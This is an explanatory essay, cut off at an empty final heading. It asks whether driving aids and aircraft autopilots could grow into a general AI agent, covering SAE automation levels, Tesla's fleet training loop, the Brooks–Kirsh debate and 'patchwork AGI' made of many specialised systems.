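# Whether driving aids and autopilots could grow into a general AI agent

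## What driving aids and autopilots do, and what a general agent would have to do

Driving aids control a car's speed, steering or both while a human driver watches the road. An aircraft autopilot moves the controls so that the aircraft holds a height, heading or route the pilot has chosen. Both are examples of supervised autonomy, in which a machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and must be ready to take over. Aircraft have used autopilots for most of the history of aviation, and in some cities cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

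A general agent is a system that can pursue many kinds of goals in many settings, making and revising its own plans. People disagree about whether driving aids and autopilots could grow into one. Some expect a single such system to take on more tasks until it can do nearly all of them. Others would combine many specialised systems. A third group thinks general ability comes from elsewhere, chiefly from large models trained on text and images, and that driving is just one of many uses for it. To judge these views, it helps to know what existing systems do, which is less than the word "autopilot" suggests.

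### Holding a target

Driving aids and autopilots use feedback control loops. A sensor measures some quantity, and a controller subtracts the measurement from a target value set outside the loop. An actuator, such as a motor, brake or valve, then works to shrink the difference, and the sensor measures again. In a simple version, the correction is proportional to the error, u = K(r − y), where r is the target, y is the measurement, K is a constant the engineer picks, and u is the command to the actuator. A household thermostat is even simpler, turning the heating on below the set temperature and off above it.

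Adaptive cruise control with lane centring runs two of these loops at once. The speed loop uses a radar or camera to measure the distance to the car ahead. The driver sets a maximum speed and, usually, a following gap in seconds. At 30 metres per second, a two-second gap is 60 metres. If the radar measures 50, the error is 10 metres, and the controller reduces power or brakes until the gap is back to 60. When there is no car ahead, the target is the driver's chosen speed. The steering loop uses a camera to find the lane lines. Its target is the middle of the lane, which is normally set by the manufacturer rather than the driver, and its error is the car's sideways distance from the middle.

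Driving aids have trouble where the lane lines fade, or where something appears on the road that the sensors do not recognise. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations approval rules for this class of system, the manufacturer declares the boundaries within which the system is meant to assist. A system that detects that it is outside them goes into an inactive stand-by mode and sends no commands. But detection can fail, and UNECE expects the driver to catch what the system misses, so the rules also require the car to monitor the driver. It checks for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, gives warnings, and brings itself to a complete stop if the driver does not respond. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring picks up physical signs of inattention but cannot directly detect when a driver's mind wanders, and that drivers are likely to supervise the system less closely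 the better it works.

Aircraft autopilots use similar loops. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes them mode by mode in *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of its *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009) for pilots of small aircraft. To hold an altitude, the pilot presses a button on reaching it. The autopilot takes the barometric pressure at that moment as its target, and whenever the pressure drifts, electric actuators called servos adjust the aircraft's pitch to bring it back. To follow a route, the pilot enters waypoints into a navigation computer. The autopilot steers towards the active waypoint, and when the aircraft arrives, the computer moves on to the next. This ordinary navigation mode steers only left and right, so the pilot or another mode has to control altitude.

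None of these loops checks whether the target makes sense. The FAA warns that an aircraft in heading mode will fly the selected heading until it runs out of fuel. Most of the autopilots in the chapter also do not control engine power, so if a pilot selects a faster climb than the engine can sustain, the nose will rise until the wing stalls (loses its lift). Flight manuals set a minimum height above the ground for using the autopilot, and many discourage or prohibit altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence. Some units disengage automatically when the controls reach their limits.

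In all these cases the pilot takes over, but only if they notice the need to. An FAA notice on autopilot certification describes an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet when its crew saw failure lights for the navigation system. They cross-checked their instruments and found the aircraft already in a steep bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered it, but nobody was hurt.

### Where a system works, and who catches it when it fails

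Engineers have names for the two things that went wrong, or nearly wrong, in these examples. The names come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry reference document maintained by SAE International, the automotive engineers' association. An operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. For an aircraft, the equivalent conditions include airspace, height and turbulence, and the flight manual lists many of them.

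The fallback is the person or system that makes the situation safe when the automation fails or reaches its limits. BSI, the British standards body, lists the usual triggers: a mechanical breakdown, an automation failure, departure from the operational design domain, or a human driver who ignores a request to resume driving. A car that cannot continue its trip ends in what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, such as being parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep flying it until it lands, which makes the job harder to hand to a simple backup.

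SAE sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one axis each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
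| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but UNECE and many others also use it for Level 2, the class that matters most here. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch everything, including whether conditions still suit the system. At Level 3 the system monitors the driving and enforces its own limits. The person may stop supervising but must respond when the car alerts them to take over, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Driverless operation really begins at Level 4, where the system provides its own fallback and anyone inside is a passenger who may be asleep. Level 5 removes the restriction to particular conditions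 and covers any road that a driver of ordinary skill could manage. These definitions are still current. A discussion draft of the US *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) takes its definition of "Level 5" from SAE's 2021 edition.

According to SAE International, a higher level in the table does not mean better or more sophisticated technology, so the levels don't measure progress towards machine intelligence. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the system to do, and no test can determine it. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep out nearly everything difficult, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. SAE explains that the levels combine two independent things, the system's role and the conditions it works in, into a single number.

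Another limit applies at every level of automation. SAE's definition of the driving task leaves out the choice of when and where to travel, so even a Level 5 car needs someone to enter a destination. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because, in its view, even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

### Breadth and independence

Whether such a machine is already an agent depends on the definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, includes anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, so even a thermostat qualifies. One of the more demanding definitions, by Shavit and colleagues, covers systems that contribute to goals over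 an extended period without their behaviour being specified in advance. An autopilot in altitude mode clearly fails that test, and a driverless taxi meets it in part, since nobody scripts its response to each pedestrian. Because the definitions differ so much, a general agent is better judged by how many kinds of task it can do and how much it does without people.

Generality and autonomy are separate properties. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do competently, and autonomy is how much it does without human direction or checking. The best-known scheme for keeping them apart is "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out in *Position* (2023). They grade a system's performance against skilled adults, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and separately record whether it is narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general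 (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people choose which level to use.

Morris and colleagues briefly apply the scheme to self-driving cars. They judge that a Level 5 car would probably still count as narrow AI, though of the fourth or fifth performance grade, meaning that it would do its job at least as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults and perhaps better than anyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to define AGI, rates the framework highly for making explicit that a system need not be autonomous to be general.

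But a two-way split between narrow and general is too coarse for tracking a gradual transition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and they propose a scale from 0 to 5 for each property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, also records their objection. On the generality scale, 1 means a single task, 2 a closely related set of tasks, 3 several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, and 5 everything people can do cognitively. On the autonomy scale, 2 means that a person must stay engaged and ready to take control, 4 that the system acts alone in certain circumstances, and 5 that it needs no oversight anywhere. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the taxi, the chatbot and the tool-using model below; the ratings for the thermostat and the autopilot are estimates on the same scales.

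| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft autopilot | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Driverless taxi (Waymo) | 2 | 4 |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | 3 | 2 |
| AI agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 3 | 3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and language models with tools have become much more capable since, so a current one should get the same marks or higher. The thermostat's low mark for autonomy is debatable, because it runs for years unsupervised. But people leave it alone because a wrong temperature does little harm, so a lack of supervision can reflect low stakes rather than high ability.

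The taxi ranks higher than the chatbot on autonomy but lower on generality. Each step up SAE's levels gives a car more autonomy or widens the conditions in which it can drive, but doesn't add tasks other than driving. The exact scores are informed judgements and shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's, so it suits vehicles, while their generality scale counts cognitive tasks and suits language models. Morris and colleagues also give priority to cognitive skills. They count physical skills towards generality but don't require them, so a system could qualify as general without being able to drive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the "Levels of AGI", also finds that existing tests miss part of the range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Still, the gap between taxi and chatbot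 is wide enough that some error in the scores wouldn't erase it.

### Six changes

A system or group of systems would have to change in six ways to move from the autopilot's place in that table to a general agent's.

1. Wider scope. The operational design domain grows, from motorways to all roads or from cruising to every phase of flight, and the set of tasks grows beyond driving or flying altogether.

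2. Withdrawal of supervision. People stop watching the system moment by moment, then stop serving as its fallback, and eventually stop checking most of what it does.

3. Representations shared across tasks. A representation is the internal form in which a system holds information about its surroundings. Sharing means that several tasks draw on the same one, so that what the system learned about moving objects while driving, say, is available when it does something else.

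4. Coordination between skills. Some part of the system selects which skill to use when, passes results from one to another and resolves conflicts between them. An autopilot has a small, fixed version of this when it switches from climbing to holding altitude at the height the pilot selected.

5. Planning towards goals not fixed in advance. The system accepts a goal that its designers never listed, breaks it into steps and revises the steps when circumstances change.

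6. Learning after deployment. The system acquires new skills while in use, without its makers having to build and install each one. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, because nobody can optimise a system beforehand for every use to which people might put it.

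## The view that one narrow system can be extended until it is general

The most direct way to make those six changes would be to take one working system and keep extending it. A car that drives well on motorways would learn to drive in cities, and then anywhere. By then, supporters argue, its software would have learned so much about the physical world that it could also run a robot in a factory or a kitchen. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is the best-known supporter of this view. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed an earlier version, which was to start with machines about as clever as insects and work up to advanced intelligence.

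### From the car to the robot

Musk developed the argument over several months of 2021. In April he wrote that unsupervised driving everywhere would mean solving a "major part of real-world AI". His reason, reported in Fox Business's *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, was that the whole road system suits brains with eyes, or "biological neural nets with optical imagers". He repeated the claim in a 3 July post, which appears in Information Age's *Musk making self driving cars is difficult*, and added that he hadn't expected the problem to be so hard.

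At a Tesla event in August, Musk announced a humanoid robot, later named Optimus, played on stage by a person in a costume. According to The Drive's *Person in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor*, he said that Tesla's cars already had networks for recognising and navigating the world, so "it kind of makes sense to put that onto a humanoid form". He also claimed that robots with the cars' driving systems would eventually go to the shop for a list of groceries, though the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can 'raise the roof'* (2022) notes that he gave no date.

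Musk has since gone further, saying on 4 March 2026 that Tesla could be the first company to build artificial general intelligence in "humanoid/atom-shaping" form, meaning in a machine that physically handles things. Finviz's *Elon Musk*, an article on an investor site, reports that he considers the driving data from Tesla's cars one of the company's main assets for building it. Musk's forecasts are weak evidence by themselves. He predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, but eWeek's *Elon Musk* reports no sign of them.

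Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gives a more technical version of this view. In a June 2026 talk, he described cars and humanoids as two forms of one kind of machine, which takes in a lot of sensor data and puts out a small number of actions. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, added a third form, "digital Optimus", which operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse and keyboard. If driving, carrying boxes and filling in a spreadsheet are all the same kind of problem, one training method might work for all of them.

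Driving systems do turn sensor readings into actions, but so does almost any controller, including a thermostat. This alone doesn't show that a driving system could become general. The argument has to rest on what a driving network learns and whether that is useful for controlling a different kind of machine.

Other companies are trying similar approaches. On 25 November 2026, the Chinese carmaker XPENG announced a common design for its cars and its humanoid robot, IRON. *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026) reports that the cars and robot share computing resources, data infrastructure and some control and safety technology, but each keeps specialised abilities for its own work. Wayve in Britain and comma.ai in the United States also train end-to-end driving systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor input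 into control output.

### How a fleet trains a network

The view depends on a loop that turns ordinary driving into better software, starting with cameras that record while customers drive. About 400,000 Teslas had the company's most advanced driving software in June 2023, and 1.3 million had it by June 2026. The news site Teslarati reported from an October 2025 talk by Elluswamy that the whole fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is over four million hours, far more than anyone could use, and nearly all of it is uneventful.

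Engineers therefore need a way to find the useful moments, and supervision gives them one. When a driver grabs the wheel or hits the brake, the preceding seconds probably contain a mistake by the software. The signal is rough, because drivers also take over when they are nervous or have changed their minds about where to go, and they let some errors pass. But it narrows millions of hours to a set of clips worth examining.

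Other valuable clips involve no takeover. In one that Elluswamy showed, a car ahead loses grip on a slippery road, spins and hits a barrier. The Tesla begins to slow while the other car is still moving out of its path, before there is anything to avoid. Engineers can't easily stage such events, so they search the fleet's recordings for them and add them to a collection used for training and testing.

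Rare cases matter because the network has so many inputs. Elluswamy's illustration assumes seven cameras and thirty seconds of history, which come to roughly two billion tokens (the small units of data that a network processes). The network has to reduce these to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration. Many accidental patterns in the inputs will match the right answer in any limited set of examples. If branches happened to be waving in most of the clips where a driver braked, the network might learn to brake for branches. It can learn to tell causes from coincidences only if its examples are varied and include strange ones.

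The clips then need labels that specify what the network should have perceived. Human labelling would be far too slow at this scale, so Tesla automates it, as Elluswamy (2023) explained in *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*. Several cars pass through the same place on different days and send in their video and movement data. Software aligns the trips and builds one three-dimensional model of the scene. Other networks, which run on Tesla's computers rather than in the car, then mark the lanes and traffic lights. Software that runs afterwards has an advantage over software in a moving car because it can use the entire recording, including what happened next.

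Tesla retrains the driving network on this material. Most of its competitors, in Elluswamy's account, still use separate modules for perceiving the scene, predicting what others will do and planning a path. He prefers a single network because information is lost at every boundary between modules, and because engineers can't write down all the judgements that driving involves. In one of his examples, a car meets a deep puddle on an empty road with a long view. It is better to go round the puddle, even though that breaks a sensible rule against entering the oncoming lane. Another example is a clip of a car waiting for some chickens to cross, including one that lags behind, although nobody at Tesla wrote a rule for that situation.

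A single network is harder to inspect than a set of modules. Tesla partly makes up for this by training its network to produce additional outputs, such as the positions of vehicles, the edges of the road and descriptions in words. When the car does something wrong, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the distance to a parked car or failed to recognise that cones had closed the road.

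Before release, engineers have to show that the new version fixes old mistakes without introducing others. One method, called shadow mode, is to run the software in customers' cars without letting it send commands. Engineers then compare what it would have done with what the driver did. But traffic responds to the driver's actions, so they can't see what would have happened if the car had followed the software's choice.

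A world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change, can fill that gap. Elluswamy described it as the driving network with its inputs and outputs rearranged. In simplified notation:

aₜ = π(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the scene, including its recent past, a is the car's action and t is the time step. The driving network π picks an action, the world model W generates the scene that would result, and the two can alternate for as long as engineers want. In one case, a Tesla passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the clip with newer software, which steered wider. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in. But W learns from the same fleet as π, so it is probably least reliable where recordings are scarce, which is also where π most needs testing.

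The last step is to reuse parts of the trained system in a different body. Tesla's clearest example is the occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that each one has something in it, along with how its contents are moving. The network doesn't have to identify the object. A fallen tree and a parked lorry both count as filled space, which a robot needs to avoid as much as a car does. Elluswamy said in 2023 that the car and the robot already shared this network and a few others. By 2026 Tesla was also using its world-modelling method to generate video of Optimus walking through a factory, with different views depending on which way the robot turned.

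These examples are about seeing and moving around, where cars and humanoids have most in common. A humanoid also has to use its hands, and recordings from cars contain nothing about how hard to grip a cup. This difference appears to matter in practice, as Monika reports that XPENG runs a separate facility to collect and test robot data, covering more than 250 uses in 15 categories of job. The facility uses data-processing and evaluation tools from the car business, so some of what XPENG carries over is tools for developing skills, not the skills themselves. The company is also training a model called WorldGPT on robot arms and boats that it doesn't make, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026).

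### What the loop changes and what it leaves alone

The loop is better at widening the conditions in which a system can drive than at making any of the other five changes that separate an autopilot from a general agent. Elluswamy said that Tesla's software worked in China when Tesla first released it there, although the company hadn't trained it on any Chinese data. In one clip from China, the car meets another on a narrow mountain road and reverses a long way until there is room to pass. Tesla chose the clips, so they show that the software can do such things, but not how often it fails. Still, a system that had only memorised American roads couldn't have done this.

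The loop also produces representations that several tasks can share. The occupancy network, which was carried over from cars to robots, is a modest example. The loop can help reduce supervision too, since a better network needs fewer takeovers. But takeovers are a source of information for the loop, and they become rarer as the system improves. Once there is no driver, the company has to learn from collisions, near misses, stranded cars and simulation.

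It does much less for the remaining changes. Coordination inside a driving network covers steering and speed, not the choice between driving and some unrelated skill. Planning is a mixed case. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the model finds the road blocked, reasons in words that it can't go straight, and concludes that it needs a new route. The model revises its plan, but someone else supplied the destination. XPENG assigns the interpretation of goals, reasoning and task planning to a separate part of its design, called System 2, and leaves moment-to-moment action and control to two others. Its engineers apparently don't expect planning to develop from steering by itself.

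Tesla's fleet improves in use because engineers at the company select the data, train a new version and send it out. Learning after deployment is the easiest change to credit to this loop by mistake. A general agent would pick up a new skill without waiting for its maker to retrain it.

Aircraft autopilots are a much poorer starting point than driving aids. Those described in the previous section follow control rules that engineers wrote, so a pilot who switches one off provides no example for a network to learn from. An aircraft maker could replace the rules with a trained network, but would then have to satisfy regulators about each new version. There is also less to learn. Altitude hold works from a pressure reading, and even a perfect version would contain almost nothing that a household robot could use. Driving looks more promising because a driving system has to interpret the many people,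 animals and objects on the road.

### Brooks's creatures and Kirsh's objection

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed a different way of extending a simple machine, which was to build complete "Creatures" step by step. Robot designers usually split the software into stages, with one to describe the room, another to make a plan and another to carry it out. Brooks split it by activity into layers, each of which linked sensors directly to movement and did one whole job, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. Once a layer worked reliably in a real building, engineers added another that could override it, so at every step they had a complete robot that could look after itself, if only in a simple way.

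Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, shows how far this could go. It wandered through offices, found drink cans and carried them back to where it had started. It had no plan or map, though to an onlooker it seemed to have both. No part of it kept information for more than three seconds, and the parts that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm faced one. The arm began to move when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. While the hand was closed, the robot followed a different set of rules for doorways, which led it home.

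An aircraft autopilot is more like Herbert than Tesla's network is. Fixed rules determine which of the autopilot's modes is in control, and it works without a general picture of the world. Brooks bet that adding more layers of this kind could eventually produce thought.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted that a narrow system could be extended until it was general. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he responded to Brooks's suggestion that 97 per cent of human activity might need no concepts. By a concept he meant the ability to recognise what different things have in common and to combine that idea with others, including in thoughts about situations that haven't happened. Kirsh accepted that people and animals can do a surprising amount without concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw, for instance, needs a good eye for corners and edges but no plan, because a correctly placed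 piece never makes a later one impossible to place.

That works only when the scene itself contains enough clues to choose the next action, and when a wrong choice does no lasting harm. It fails for tasks that depend on things out of sight, on other people's intentions or on advice. Kirsh used driving as an example. He often drove home "on autopilot", but he sometimes had to choose between a boulevard and the highway by thinking about what each would be like. SAE International's definition of the driving task leaves out such choices of route and destination.

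He also saw a problem with adding layers. A robot that recognises a drink can by a streak of red and a shiny round surface has learned nothing that helps it recognise a coffee cup, so engineers have to add another layer for the cup and more for other objects. A robot that represented shape and weight could recognise the similarity between can and cup. Goals are a harder problem. A simple creature can open the refrigerator and take whatever satisfies its strongest urge, but a household robot making someone a midnight snack has to weigh taste, diet, appearance and comfort, which have no fixed order of priority.

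Kirsh's revisions, finished by January 1988, predate some of the robots that Brooks later used in his defence. Brooks told critics that they had misread him, and that he rejected only the central, all-purpose descriptions that AI researchers favoured, not all representation. A later robot, Toto, built a map of an office from landmarks and used it to find its way, although no central part of the machine held or read the map. Brooks also pointed to studies of brain damage as evidence that human knowledge isn't stored in one central place. He admitted that it was an open question whether his method could reach arbitrary complexity, but said the same was true of his rivals' methods. His robots had learned to coordinate their legs and calibrate their sensors, but not to add new behaviours of their own.

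Driving networks have since partly supported both Brooks and Kirsh. Brooks was right that a machine can do a lot by dealing with the real world directly, without a hand-written theory of roads. But the networks that succeeded are full of internal representations, as Kirsh expected, and these seem to be what lets them cope with unfamiliar streets. Occupancy is what Kirsh called an intermediate representation, which describes the surroundings for a particular purpose but can't be used for wider reasoning. The fleet loop also removes some of the labour that worried Kirsh, since engineers can retrain the network instead of adding a layer for every new object.

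His point about goals has held up better. A driver's aims are few and fairly stable: avoid collisions, obey the law, reach the destination and keep the passengers comfortable. More driving data will help a network balance those aims better, but it is hard to see how it would teach a machine to adopt new ones. Kirsh warned against drawing strong conclusions about complex creatures from early success with insect-like ones, a mistake that critics of AI call the first-step fallacy. Brooks himself now doubts that general-purpose humanoid robots will arrive soon.

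### Is driving "AI-complete"?

A supporter of the extension view could reply that driving already requires the harder abilities, even if nobody trained for them separately. Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take general, human-level intelligence. The informal term borrows from "NP-complete", a computer science label for the hardest problems in a large class. If driving is AI-complete, a system that fully solved it would have general intelligence.

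1. Driving on any road, without supervision and as well as a competent person, requires general understanding.
2. A certain system drives in that way.
3. Therefore, that system has general understanding.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Musk's words support only a weaker version of the first premise, since he spoke of a "large part" of real-world AI, not all of it.

The forum essay *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* lists cases that make the first premise plausible. People might box a car in and force it off the road, throw paint at its cameras, or dress as road workers to rob it. Roads collapse, and landslides cover them. To recognize a fake road worker, a driver has to know something about uniforms, theft and how people behave when they lie, none of which is about driving.

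But a car doesn't have to understand every situation to handle it acceptably. It can slow down, stop, back away or call for help, and a crude response is often enough. One question in the essay itself is whether better-than-human driving in normal traffic could make up for worse-than-human driving in extreme cases. If it could, a car might match a competent person on average without the understanding that the argument requires. The first premise would then be true only if the car had to match people in the strange cases too. Morris and colleagues evidently don't accept the premise for ordinary purposes, since they class even a Level 5 car as narrow.

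Chess is a reason for caution. Many people once thought that playing it at the highest level would require general intelligence, but in 1997 a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion. The Tesla that slowed for a spinning car may have a deep grasp of how vehicles move, but we can't tell from this whether it knows anything about thieves.

A more immediate problem with the second premise is that current driverless services don't drive everywhere. In June 2026 Tesla's unsupervised taxis operated in three Texas cities, while drivers on several continents used its supervised software. The essay makes a similar point about Waymo, whose cars work in constrained urban areas. An operator can choose a city with mild weather, leave out difficult roads and suspend the service in a storm. Each restriction removes some situations that would require general understanding, so success within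 those limits is not evidence that the car has it.

Remote help covers many of the remaining situations. Operators of driverless taxis employ staff who can look through a stranded car's cameras and advise it, for instance on how to get round a blocked lane. A small number of people can support a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that cars get stuck once every 10,000 miles and that the fleet covers a million miles a day. Staff would then handle 100 calls a day, which at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, or two to three working shifts. Passengers would see cars that almost always cope, but a few people in an office would be supplying the general understanding.

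Even a car that could drive without a set boundary or help from a remote office wouldn't prove that a driving system can be extended until it is general. Its makers might have started with a large model trained on text and images and then taught it to drive, in which case its general understanding wouldn't have come from driving.

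## The view that many narrow systems can be joined into a general one

On this view, a driving system could be part of a general AI agent without becoming general itself. Car software would keep driving, autopilots would keep flying, other systems would handle speech, accounts or medical images, and engineers would connect them. A person could then give the combined system almost any job, and it would select the parts it needed. The steering network would never have to learn about groceries, whereas in Musk's plan for Optimus it would. But the connections would have to work, and supporters have to explain where missing parts would come from.

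### From a society of agents to a market of services

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of a great many small processes, none of them intelligent. He called them agents, though a single agent might only close a hand.

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others, which start the tower, add blocks and stop. The one that adds blocks relies on agents for finding a block, getting it and putting it in place, and those rely on others for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder contains no knowledge of blocks, yet to anyone watching, the child appears to know how to build towers. No agent is permanently in charge. The agent for playing competes with those for eating and sleeping, and it weakens relative to them if the agents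 under it conflict for long over whether to build the tower or knock it down.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected top-down AI, which started from reasoning and language, to join with bottom-up AI, which started from sensing and movement. His own work was bottom-up. In *Robots That Rove* (1985), he argued that mobile robots were the most likely route to solving problems such as common sense, because in animals intelligence seems to follow from mobility. In *The Universal Robot*, he later ranked machines by their animal equivalents, placing machines without computers at the level of single-celled organisms and the best robots of the time at the level of simple invertebrates.

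In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec predicted that the bottom-up route would meet the top-down one more than half way. He compared this to the golden spike that joined the two halves of the first American transcontinental railway. He expected robots to supply the practical competence that reasoning programs lacked. Kirkus Reviews quoted his forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, that is, by 2038. Driving aids and autopilots belong to the bottom-up route, since they sense and move but do very little reasoning.

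Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes general ability as a growing set of services, each limited to one kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. He calls the end point comprehensive AI services. The set keeps growing because one of the services is building new ones. AI systems can take over the tasks of AI research, such as searching for better network designs and testing them, one at a time. The set becomes general once it can produce a competent system for whatever people ask of it, even if no single system can do everything.

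Drexler gives the example of a self-driving car that talks to its passengers, which would have separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the speaker means. He thinks it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both skilful driving and witty conversation. Separate components can also help each other. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on roads may not predict it, but they often chase balls on playgrounds. A model of human behaviour trained on both could warn the driving system. Tesla instead relies on a single network.

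Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a general system could form, without anyone planning it, from a group of AI agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills. They call this "patchwork AGI". Their main reason is that the most powerful model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops. Specialists can also work in parallel and check each other's output, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, offer a mathematical argument that dividing tasks among specialists beats training one model on all of them.

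### How the parts would work together

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork with a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. It asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

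Vehicles could take part in the same way. For example, an island clinic that needs a spare part for a scanner by tomorrow could give the job to a collection of systems that includes driverless vans and pilotless aircraft. The collection would need five things.

1. A registry of skills. Each system has to be listed with what it can do and within what limits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents register roles, such as "data analyst", which would also determine what information they can see and what actions they can take. A van's entry would look much like its operational design domain. Vehicles are well suited to this, because their makers already have to work out such limits.

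2. A common protocol. Systems from different makers need an agreed format for requests and results. Two existing standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to sources of data, and Agent2Agent, for communication between agents. The van would have to accept a message such as "collect this package by four o'clock" and be able to answer that the road is closed. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

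3. An orchestrator, which splits the task into parts and assigns them. It has to find a supplier, buy the part, book the van and the aircraft, and make sure that the aircraft doesn't leave before the van arrives. If fog closes the airfield, it needs another plan.

4. Shared memory. The van and the aircraft both need the weight of the package, so some system has to record it where both can find it. A shared database can also fill up with rubbish. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that add unverified summaries or near-copies of existing entries, which make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. They propose a fee that rises with redundancy, so that an agent would pay heavily to add an entry that was 95 per cent redundant.

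5. A way to commission missing skills. Perhaps nothing in the registry can unload the aircraft on the island. The collection then has to train a system to do it, buy the skill from elsewhere or hire a person.

Drexler has a more detailed proposal for matching tasks to services. A trained network turns each task and each service into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that a task ends up close to the services that suit it. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

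sim(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

Here t is the task's vector and s is the service's. A value near 1 means they point in almost the same direction, while two random vectors with many dimensions usually score close to 0. The system picks the services with the highest scores. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds. But this search only finds services that resemble a task. Someone or something still has to work out that delivering a scanner part involves a purchase, a drive and a flight.

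Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. When a task falls into a gap, a slower system takes over and trains a new service for it, which requires data and computing power only the first time. If that fails, broader and more expensive research systems look for a new design or training method. The collection would then be able to acquire a skill without waiting for engineers, which Tesla's fleet cannot do. This works only if AI systems can do the research, so much of the generality in Drexler's account depends on how far they can automate it.

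A collection of narrow systems can use people to fill some of its gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical jobs while the collection set the objectives and coordinated the work. By that standard, the collection loses little generality if it pays an islander to carry a box from the aircraft to the clinic. The remote staff who advise stranded driverless taxis are a harder case, because they supply judgement that a general system is supposed to have.

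No single test would reveal that a patchwork AGI had emerged, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.
- The most capable groups of agents manage increasingly complex tasks.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into stable, closely connected groups that act as lasting "intelligence cores".

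The change might be gradual, in which case trends would be more informative than any threshold. It might also be sudden, if a better orchestrator let the same agents do much more together. Most of these signs could appear in a system that is far from general. A delivery company's vans, aircraft and booking software can do together what none of them can do alone, and they may well form a stable core. The breadth required by the first sign would distinguish a general system from one like this.

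### Doing any task and having goals

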